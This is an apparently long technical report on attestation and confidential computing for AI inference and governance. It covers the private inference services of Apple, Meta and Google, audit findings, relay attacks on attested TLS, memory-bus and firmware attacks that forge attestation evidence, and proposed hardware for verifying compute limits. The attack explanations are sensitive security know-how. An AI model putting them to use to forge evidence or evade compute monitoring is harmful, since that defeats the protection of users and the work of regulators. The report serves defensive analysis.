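Approved software can still send data out. If the model triggers a web search, the CVM sends a query in plain text to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta allows five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, so as many as 500 characters per prompt can leave the protected environment this way. Users can see these queries and turn web search off.

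### Why the phone needs a public log

The company with the rented server can compare a measurement with the hash of its own software. A WhatsApp user has no such reference value, and Meta releases a new CVM image every week. If Meta sent each phone a list of approved hashes, it could build a version that copies messages and approve it only for one journalist's phone. The AMD processor would report the hash of this version correctly, and the phone would accept it.

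A transparency log makes such a special build visible. Entries can be added to this public list, but none can be removed unnoticed. The phone accepts only software with proof that it is in the log, so Meta would have to publish the special build's hash there, where researchers could find it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) names Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, as a model.

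Many logs use a hash tree to prove that nobody has rewritten them. For four entries A, B, C and D, the keeper calculates

root = H(H(H(A) || H(B)) || H(H(C) || H(D)))

To prove that C is in the log, the keeper supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The phone calculates the root from these and C, then compares it with the published root. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. The keeper could still show one root to a victim and another to everyone else, so phones and researchers need a way to compare roots.

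Apple describes its log as cryptographically tamper-proof. Meta's log has no hash tree, and the phone relies on Cloudflare's signature on each entry. Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively, so a secretly signed entry should leave a gap in the public sequence. WhatsApp users can export a report of their requests that includes the attestation evidence and these numbers, and a researcher can compare them with the log.

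Logging exposes a malicious build but doesn't stop it from running. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software that a log entry records, and Meta can delay publication for about as long when a security fix is confidential. A malicious build could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

### Binaries, source code and reproducible builds

Researchers need the software a logged hash belongs to in order to judge it. Apple publishes the binaries (compiled programs) of every production version of PCC, with tools for running them on a Mac. It also releases some source code, including, according to AppleInsider, that of the programs that create and check PCC's attestations.

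Meta offers its binaries to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. Their hashes are in the log, so researchers can see when a model changes but not how. For web searches, researchers can inspect the code that limits a query's length, but not the model and prompt that determine which parts of a conversation go into the query.

Source code is much easier to review than a binary, but the researcher must know that the binary came from that source. A reproducible build lets the researcher check this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools insert the time or a folder name, or process files in a different order. Trail of Bits, a security firm that Meta hired, reports progress on reproducible CVM images in *What we learned about TEE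 security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), but says full reproducibility remains difficult.

### Apple's own servers and Google's

In Apple's data centres, the root of trust is the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips. Despite its name, it isn't an enclave in the SGX sense. Apple certifies keys tied to a secret in each server's Secure Enclave. The server runs only code that Apple has signed for it and can't compile new code while running. Apple's chips include their own GPU, and Apple describes no separate attestation report for it.

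An Apple phone receives a list of available servers and checks that their attested measurements match the log. It encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each server on the list. This process doesn't require a live exchange of evidence with a single server.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the chips, certifies them, writes the software and runs the servers. If it certified a key that it kept outside any real server, the software log wouldn't reveal this. Apple responds by controlling the supply chain. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, several teams check the server again on arrival, and an outside observer monitors the process.

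In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, while continuing to run the service on its own chips. The new servers have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists two safeguards against a compromised supplier. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware, and attestation for any component that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

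InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that an attacker can no longer break the chain of trust by compromising a single vendor. This would improve on NVIDIA's standard arrangement, in which only NVIDIA vouches for the GPU's firmware. However, Apple doesn't say in its announcement which second root of trust covers the GPU.

Apple also includes the host's software in the trusted computing base, because a malicious host could attack a CVM through side channels. Confidential computing normally leaves this software out. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google and Apple developed an open-source host system so that outsiders could inspect it.

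The Google Cloud version began as a preview. Apple said this version would gradually reach the full set of protections over the summer, and promised more details in a new security guide later in 2026.

### Keys for attested machines only

Google's service relies on a secret key that the company gives only to approved servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a server first signs evidence with a factory-installed key in its Titan chip and sends it to an internal Google service. If the measurements in this evidence match Google's reference values, the server receives the secret key. Phones communicate only with servers that can prove they have the secret key.

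The phone's encrypted connection ends at a frontend server in an AMD-based confidential virtual machine. The frontend passes the request to servers with Google's TPU accelerators, and the servers verify each other's credentials before exchanging data. The phone therefore depends on a chain of checks, in which Google's own service checks the TPU servers. If that service gave the key to an unapproved server, the phone couldn't detect it.

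When the service launched in November 2025, Google published only the hashes of its application binaries, though outside auditors could examine the binaries and source code. Google also planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence, so the service may have become more open since then.

| Service | Hardware that anchors trust | Is the accelerator attested? | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
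| PCC on Apple's chips | Secure Enclave | No separate report, as the GPU is in the same chip | All binaries and some source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | The GPU can sign its own report | All binaries and the host's source code |
| Private Processing | AMD processor | Yes, the CVM checks the GPU | Binaries, but no models or prompts |
| Private AI Compute (at launch) | Titan chip and AMD processor | Google checks the TPU servers internally | Hashes for everyone, code for auditors |

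Asad and colleagues protect model weights in a similar way, by releasing the decryption key only after attestation.

Releasing the key to a whole CVM may be too permissive. On clusters managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many machines, an administrator may be able to open a command line inside a running CVM and read the key without changing the CVM's start-up measurement. *EnclaveX* therefore attests in two stages. Its key service first checks the CVM and the GPU. A module in the CVM's operating-system kernel then hashes the AI application, and the key service releases the key to that application only.

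### Keeping requests away from a chosen server

An attacker who has physically tampered with one server might still make it pass attestation. All three services therefore try to stop the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to that server.

The phone connects through an outside company's relay, so the operator doesn't see the phone's IP address when choosing a server. The phone authenticates with a token that doesn't identify the user. Apple's tokens use blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it, so the server can't recognise the token later. As a result, the system that assigns servers has no information it could use to single out a user.

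If one of 10,000 servers is compromised and each request goes to a random server, a single request has a 0.01% chance of reaching the compromised one. A user who makes 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of reaching it at least once. The attacker would obtain some people's data but couldn't choose which users to target.

Meta could also identify a user by giving them a unique public key for the relay and recognising every request encrypted with it. Fastly therefore distributes the keys, although Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two ways that changing keys could still de-anonymise users. Some WhatsApp features also bypass the relay once Meta has assigned a server, which can reveal the user's IP address. For these features, Meta relies on choosing randomly among a minimum number of servers and strictly limiting retries.

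### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch. They found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones open. Four of the findings show how a server could pass attestation without being safe:

- **Unmeasured settings.** The CVM loaded a configuration file after the hardware had measured it. A Meta insider could have used a setting called LD_PRELOAD to make the CVM load malicious code without changing the measurement. Meta now rejects such settings.
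- **Imaginary devices.** The hypervisor supplies tables that tell the operating system which hardware is present. Nothing measured these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have invented a device with access to the CVM's private memory. Meta changed the bootloader to verify them.
- **False firmware versions.** The phone believed the version number in the attestation report, which compromised AMD firmware could fake. AMD's certificate for the signing key also states the version, and the phone now checks it there.
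- **No freshness.** The report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one CVM and copied its report and keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely. Meta added a nonce from the phone.

Trail of Bits considers these faults in Meta's implementation, not in TEEs themselves. That is fair, but other implementations could easily repeat the first two, because a CVM needs many files and settings from an untrusted host.

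NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries in a report dated August 2025 and also audited Google's service. Google says its auditor confirmed that the design met strict privacy and security guidelines.

### Attested TLS: the right software on the wrong machine

By October 2025, researchers had found that a phone could receive valid, fresh evidence from an approved server while the phone's encrypted connection went to an attacker. The problem is in attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. WhatsApp and several other systems send the attestation evidence during this handshake.

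Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested such designs with ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. They required that evidence belong to one connection only:

If a server produces evidence on a connection and a client accepts that evidence, the client's connection has the same secret as the server's.

If the evidence depends only on the phone's nonce, an attacker can break this rule as follows:

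1. The phone tries to reach the service, but the attacker answers.
2. The attacker connects to a genuine server and forwards the phone's nonce.
3. The genuine server returns valid evidence containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the phone, which accepts it and encrypts the user's messages with keys that it shares with the attacker.

Checking the signature and nonce doesn't reveal the attack, because the evidence is genuine and fresh. The evidence proves that approved software is running somewhere, but not which machine the phone is connected to.

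Adding the server's public key to the evidence makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs the matching private key. They might get it through a software bug, or from an operator who installs the key from outside the TEE. The researchers tested seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake, including combinations of nonces and public keys, and none met the rule for the keys that protect the user's data. Those keys depend on the handshake up to the server's final message, but the server produces its evidence before that message.

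The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake is complete. The evidence can then include an exporter, a value that both sides calculate from their connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the phone and the genuine server. These have different exporters, so the phone would reject evidence made for the connection to the server.

The researchers identified four affected implementations: WhatsApp's Private Processing, Cocos AI, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a demonstration project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. It describes an attacker who extracts the server's temporary private key. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 but describes the attack as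 complex and dependent on local access.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) records the responses. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026, and Edgeless Systems published one for Contrast in July. The consortium's project was declared vulnerable and archived the same month. The paper also predicts ten more vulnerabilities of this kind, with preliminary severity estimates.

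The timeline shows no response from Meta. The researchers list WhatsApp's evidence as tied only to the phone's nonce, which would permit the simple attack above. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the evidence also covers a public key newly generated for each request. If the app works as described, an attacker would have to steal the matching private key before the handshake ended. This is much harder, but attestation still takes place during the handshake. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the handshake instead of the nonce alone.

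One affected proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) was withdrawn in July 2026. A successor keeps the evidence in the handshake and adds another attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later check may stop relay attacks but makes the earlier one unnecessary. Their document is their own proposal, not an IETF position. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the responsible IETF group is making formal verification part of its standards work.

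Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in the link between the attestation evidence and the TLS connection, and leaves the hardware root of trust intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the analysis supports him on this point. Apple's original PCC design avoids the simple relay attack because the phone encrypts each request to keys held in the servers' Secure Enclaves. An attacker who only forwards genuine evidence therefore receives a request they can't read.

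## Attacks on the hardware that attestation relies on

The relay attacks on attested TLS misused genuine evidence without compromising the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers showed that an attacker can also produce false evidence, either by stealing a CPU's attestation key or by getting a genuine processor to sign a false measurement. Most of these attacks target the CPU, but they also matter for accelerators because the CPU's report identifies the software that collects the GPU's evidence.

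### TEE.fail: encryption that repeats itself

A processor encrypts a TEE's memory, so someone who taps the wires to the memory chips sees only ciphertext (encrypted data). On current server processors this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program keeps writing "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer can't decrypt the words but can see that there are only two ciphertexts, and when one replaces the other. An observer who learns one answer some other way can work out the rest.

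In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to recover secret keys from servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They needed physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 secondhand, while an earlier study had put the cost at around $170,000. According to the paper, the first version of SGX, on PCs, had stronger encryption, which Intel gave up to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

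The TEE.fail attack extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's SGX and TDX attestation keys. Anyone with this key can certify an attestation key of their own and use it to sign any report on any computer, even one without a TEE. The server was fully updated and had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject the forged reports. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

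Researchers recovered signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The processors' ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop someone who reads the memory bus directly.

Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had exposed the same problem a few weeks earlier on DDR4, the previous type of memory. WireTap only reads memory traffic, and attackers can use it to obtain SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM also interferes with the traffic, and researchers used it to read and change SGX memory and falsify AMD's attestation. Keysight (2025) puts the cost at about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM.

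### How a stolen CPU key defeats a GPU check

Chuang and colleagues could defeat NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any key from an NVIDIA GPU. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge a CPU report that describes an honest driver and verifier even though neither is running. They can then present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.

The researchers demonstrated this with a chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting programming notebooks. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. If the company's rented server were attacked in the same way, the company would release its weights to a machine whose owner could copy them. The GPU report would still accurately describe some GPU with approved firmware, but it would give no evidence about the GPU that receives the model.

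Attacks on enclaves can also expose secrets other than attestation keys. The Secret blockchain network, which runs confidential contracts, protects them all with one master key that every validating server keeps in an SGX enclave. Without forging an attestation report, Chuang and colleagues extracted a different private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, exposing the whole network.

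### DDRop: old data that still decrypts

Memory needs freshness as much as attestation reports do. Suppose one address records whether a user may read a file, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that 1 encrypts to A7 and 0 to 3C.

| Event | Correct value | Ciphertext in memory | Value the processor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processor writes 1 | 1 | A7 | 1 |
| It then writes 0, and the write arrives | 0 | 3C | 0 |
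| It then writes 0, but the write never arrives | 0 | A7 | 1 |

In the last row, the user keeps a permission that the processor has withdrawn. A7 is a correct encryption of 1 under the right key, so it decrypts without an error. An authentication code stored next to the data wouldn't help, because the old code still matches the old data. To detect the lost write, the processor would need a version number that the attacker can't change, as in GuardNN.

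*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a small device, with parts costing $159, that makes writes to DDR5 memory disappear. The attacker needs one short visit to the server and control of its hypervisor and BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and can do the rest in software. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier devices for attacking DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The attack affects SEV-SNP, TDX and the server version of SGX. The Hacker News, in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), reports that it is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data.

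The forged reports are the most serious result for attestation. On a TDX server, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's hardware then signed a report containing the false measurement. The signing key never leaves the processor, unlike in TEE.fail, where the attacker steals a key. The signature and certificates are genuine, and a verifier would not find them on a revocation list.

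The researchers could also read the memory of another customer's CVM and then restore its original state, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. This attack worked only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. Intel also offers a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which prevents tampering between virtual machines with different keys. This mode doesn't prevent the forged report, because the attacker's virtual machine changes only records encrypted under its own key. The stronger mode therefore better protects a CVM that is already running, but a customer still can't rely on the report to decide whether a new one is genuine.

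### Mior: an attack without a visit

Mior, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in November 2026, breaks AMD's SEV-SNP without tampering with the memory hardware. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device on the PCIe link, such as a graphics card. A cloud operator normally controls all three. TEE.fail and DDRop require physical access to each server, but a privileged insider might be able to use Mior remotely on many servers at once.

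The fault is in how the platform sets up its memory protections. AMD's root of trust, the Platform Security Processor, fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. It relies on the chip's internal connections to deliver the entries. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the same research project, points out that the BIOS and the hypervisor can reconfigure these connections, although SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted. *Mior* (2026) explains that the attack lets start-up pass the security processor's checks while critical protections remain unset.

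The researchers could then read and change a CVM's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so its signed reports described the wrong software. Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests. They used a single Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no way to test them.

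Mior is at least the third attack on the same table in about a year, after RMPocalypse and Fabricked. More may follow, because the settings for the internal connections span dozens of components and the researchers think nobody can test them exhaustively. AMD's fix consists of security firmware dated 12 August and platform firmware that AMD planned to give server makers in December 2026. Many servers may therefore still lack the complete fix.

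### GPUThor: memory that changes after attestation

A correct attestation report can also become misleading if memory changes afterwards. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU, and flipped up to eight bits on an A6000. NVIDIA advised concerned owners to turn on error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in a group of bits and detects two.

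University of Toronto researchers used an attack called GPUThor to defeat the error correction meant to protect GPU memory against Rowhammer. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, an attacker could take control of the whole computer just by running an ordinary program on the GPU, and the attack worked on four Ampere-generation workstation cards.

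Ampere cards don't have NVIDIA's confidential mode, so GPUThor hasn't broken an attested GPU. Kaspersky reports that the researchers think the technique could in theory work on newer accelerators. If it did, an attacker could alter a model's weights after the CVM had checked them, and the measurements of the firmware and the weights file would still match. Detecting this would require checks during the run, as in GuardNN, which verifies authentication codes when it reads data back.

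NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA advises owners to keep error correction on, isolate the GPU's access to main memory, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs.

### The chipmakers' replies

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks on the memory connection are outside the scope of their products. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access. Intel therefore didn't plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

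AMD has, however, fixed a flaw that it called out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, in which an intruder could run code on the security processor. AMD released the fixes as an additional layer of defence. A company may therefore repair a flaw even if its scope statement excludes it. Firmware could fix the AMD flaw, whereas Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

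The companies stated these limits in technical papers well before the attacks. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD specifically promises protection against replay by a malicious hypervisor. An attack that uses a device on the memory wires doesn't contradict a strict reading of that promise. Mior does, because it requires only the access that AMD's threat model gives the attacker.

The journalist Dan Goodin writes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, however, that all three chipmakers market TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a top threat. He also counted more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances he found confusing, misleading or false. Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to address.

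Schneier's criticism is fair where a company advertises protection from the cloud provider without qualification, since the provider has physical access to the servers as well as control of the hypervisor. Excluding physical attacks matters little to customers who mainly fear hackers or a dishonest remote administrator, but those who distrust the provider itself lose much of the protection they paid for. The problem is worst in blockchain networks that anyone can join with a server at home, because the server's owner may profit from cheating and has unlimited physical access to the machine.

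### What the remedies cost

No single remedy covers all three attacks on CPU evidence:

| Remedy | TEE.fail | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh encryption | Stops the leak | Not enough on its own | Unlikely to help |
| Integrity tree | Not enough on its own | Detects lost writes | Unlikely to help |
| Firmware update | No | No | Yes |
| Revocation | Yes, once someone discovers the theft | Only by excluding the whole server | Useful for excluding old firmware |
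| Binding to a known site | Keeps outsiders away | Keeps outsiders away | No, because the attack needs no visit |

Fresh encryption mixes a changing counter into every write, so the same value gives a different ciphertext each time and an observer cannot match repeated values. An integrity tree protects the counters from replay. The original SGX used both to protect a small region of memory.

The overhead grows with the amount of memory protected. At the original SGX's rate of 56 bits for every 64 bytes of data, a server with 1 TB would need about 110 GB for the counters alone. If each step of the tree combines eight entries, the path from a block to the root has 8 steps for 512 MB and 12 for 1 TB. The processor can keep frequently used parts of the tree on the chip, but in the worst case a single read requires about a dozen more.

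Both remedies need new processors. Until those are available, programmers can store a counter next to their data before the processor encrypts it. One version, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory the data uses and requires software changes. The counter makes ciphertexts repeat less often but doesn't stop DDRop, because old data still decrypts along with its old counter.

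**Revocation** can be quite precise for flaws in firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers an earlier flaw, lists the minimum version number that a verifier should require in reports from each processor line. Servers without the fix then fail attestation until the owner updates them.

A stolen key is harder to deal with. The manufacturer first has to learn of the theft, but the server that TEE.fail compromised still looked fully trustworthy. Revoking the server's certificate would exclude the real server along with the forgeries, and wouldn't recover secrets that customers had already sent.

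Firmware updates may not help if an attacker steals the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. AMD derives the key that signs a report from a root seed in the processor combined with the firmware version, so that old firmware can't pass as new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this seed from an EPYC Milan processor using software alone. An attacker with the seed can calculate the key for the latest version and make a report from vulnerable firmware look up to date. The verifier would have to reject that processor permanently.

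**Binding evidence to a known site** is meant to keep attackers from reaching the machine, rather than to stop the physical attack itself. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a server is in a secure cloud data centre, and stricter ones that accept only listed processors. Intel suggests that owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp has protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from them.

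Someone has to keep such a list up to date as servers are replaced, and small operators without a recognised data centre may be unable to join it. The list also fails if an attacker stole a processor's key before it was added, because forged reports would then carry an approved identity. Above all, the customer has to trust whoever runs the site, which TEEs were meant to make unnecessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to install their device, and all of these are possible in a data centre with a verified address.

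## Attestation for verifying rules on AI development

Governments could use attestation to check what the owners of AI chips do with them. A regulator might limit how much computation a company may use to train one model, or two rival states might agree to run only models that have passed certain safety tests. The chip's owner is then the prover, and the regulator or the rival state is the verifier.

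Verifying rules on AI development is harder than protecting a cloud customer, who distrusts the operator but can usually trust the chipmaker. The owner of the chips has unlimited physical access to them, and if the owner is a state, it may be able to force its chipmakers to help it cheat. The verifier may also be a rival state that wants to copy the owner's model weights, so the owner will refuse any check that exposes them.

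A cloud customer wants evidence that one program ran properly, while a verifier of rules on AI development needs evidence that nothing forbidden ran on any of the chips. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) starts from a list of jobs declared by the chips' owner. The verifier has to check that the declarations are accurate, the jobs comply with the rules, and the list is complete.

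Perfect security isn't necessary against an owner who wants to stay in the agreement. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, takes from cryptography a condition for deterring such a covert cheat:

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

An owner who is ready to break the agreement openly doesn't mind detection, so only chips that refuse forbidden work would stop them.

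Gloria Z and Cankaya both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Gloria Z wants to build on existing TEEs, while Cankaya wants a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips.

### TEEs as a regulatory tool

A developer can use CVMs and confidential GPUs already on sale to prove that a particular model, safety evaluation or filter ran. The developer puts the rules into the software that serves the model. For example, it could load only approved models, pass every prompt through a safety filter and add a summary of each job to a tamper-evident log. An auditor reads the source code and requests an attestation report, much as a phone does before it sends a private AI request. The auditor learns that the filter was in place but doesn't see what users wrote.

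Gloria Z's main argument is that Apple, Meta and Google have a commercial reason to fix attestation's weaknesses, because they already use it to sell privacy. A regulator could add a list of checks to these companies' systems instead of persuading them to install a separate system.

Attestation can cover training too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method from the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a temporary key and a record of the software first loaded. The temporary key then signs all code and data that the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the complete logs can check which program and data the developer used. These checks answer the first three questions, about the device, the firmware and the loaded program.

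It doesn't establish completeness. An attestation report describes one CVM, and the owner can start a second one that runs another model without any monitoring. Gloria Z gives an example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

At this rate, the owner would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 116 days. The verifier would therefore have to account for nearly all of the capacity. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared jobs with power use and network traffic, and randomly checking whether a GPU's memory holds the declared model, but considers the problem unsolved.

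In a post, Gloria Z calls hardware auditing the biggest obstacle. A verifier can't inspect how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA made a chip or handled its keys, and physical attacks are a greater danger here because the party being checked owns the building that houses the hardware. Gloria Z still considers most of these faults fixable and hopes that shared hardware will become open, as happened with Linux and cryptographic software.

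That hope seems too optimistic for rival states. As with Caliptra, publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

The case for TEEs is much stronger within one country, where the regulator may trust the chipmaker even if it distrusts the developer. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to limit any cheating to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. The company would struggle to tamper with thousands of servers unnoticed, although they point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in faking emissions tests.

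*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that trusted execution environments on accelerators still need research before governments can rely on them, mainly because confidential computing didn't support several GPUs at once. That reason is now partly out of date, because NVIDIA supports eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. But a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, and confidential traffic between servers is still slow.

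### flexHEG: a separate processor that watches the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to AI chips a security system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The design is based on an idea by co-author David Dalrymple. An early version of the proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), already included a secure processor inside a sealed chassis.

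The design has three main parts:

- **The guarantee processor** checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules and signs statements about it. It is small and has an open design, so that outsiders can examine it more easily than a GPU.
- **The secure enclosure** surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also erases the keys, and may destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into it.
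- **The interlock** is a component on the accelerator's data path. In the full design, all data and instructions have to pass through it to enter the accelerator.

A GPU's attestation report lists the firmware the GPU started with, and the verifier has to trust the GPU's maker. The interlock instead logs what enters and leaves the accelerator while it works, and the guarantee processor signs hashes of these logs with its own key. Malicious firmware in the accelerator can't remove an entry that the interlock has already made.

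The guarantee processor can also hash the accelerator's memory at random times. In a later audit, the developer must supply memory snapshots that match these hashes, along with the code and training data that explain how one snapshot led to the next.

These records cover the loaded program and the instructions sent to the accelerator, but they don't show what its cores computed. An accelerator with altered circuits could receive an approved kernel and compute something else. GuardNN's signed instruction hashes have the same limit. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to recompute a random part of the results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 multiprocessors, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the GPU's power could double-check the work of one multiprocessor.

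### Counting computation across a cluster

A rule might cap the number of operations used to develop a model. Each interlock counts only its own accelerator's operations, but the accelerators exchange results, so the counts have to travel with the data.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B. B performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid double counting by keeping a separate entry for every accelerator. B returns the list "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", and A keeps the higher value for each entry, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take only about 30 MB.

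A developer could try to get around the cap by stopping a run, saving the half-trained model and reloading it as "external data" with a count of zero. To prevent this, the interlock hashes all incoming data and admits large amounts only if an auditor has inspected them or can confirm that the same hash existed months earlier. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

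More complex rules require a log of every operation, and this log may be much larger than Petrie and Aarne expect. They assume that an accelerator runs ten kernels per second and that each needs a 1 KB entry, so 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB of log data per second. But in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark, even a small language model launched some 40,000 kernels per second. Training uses larger kernels, and the log could abbreviate repeated sequences, but ten per second still looks far too low.

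### What the interlock's encryption would cost

Data that leaves one enclosure for another needs encryption, or the owner could read or alter it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by comparing the necessary operations with an H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. AES encryption takes roughly 50 operations per byte, and authentication adds half as many again, for a total of 75. For NVLink, which carries 900 GB per second, the share is

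(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, but its result of 0.5% fits the PCIe rate of 128 GB/s that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere. All three figures are rough, and a dedicated circuit might do the work more efficiently.

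The cost therefore depends on where the interlock sits. An interlock inside the accelerator could observe the most, but it would need the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in interlock would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

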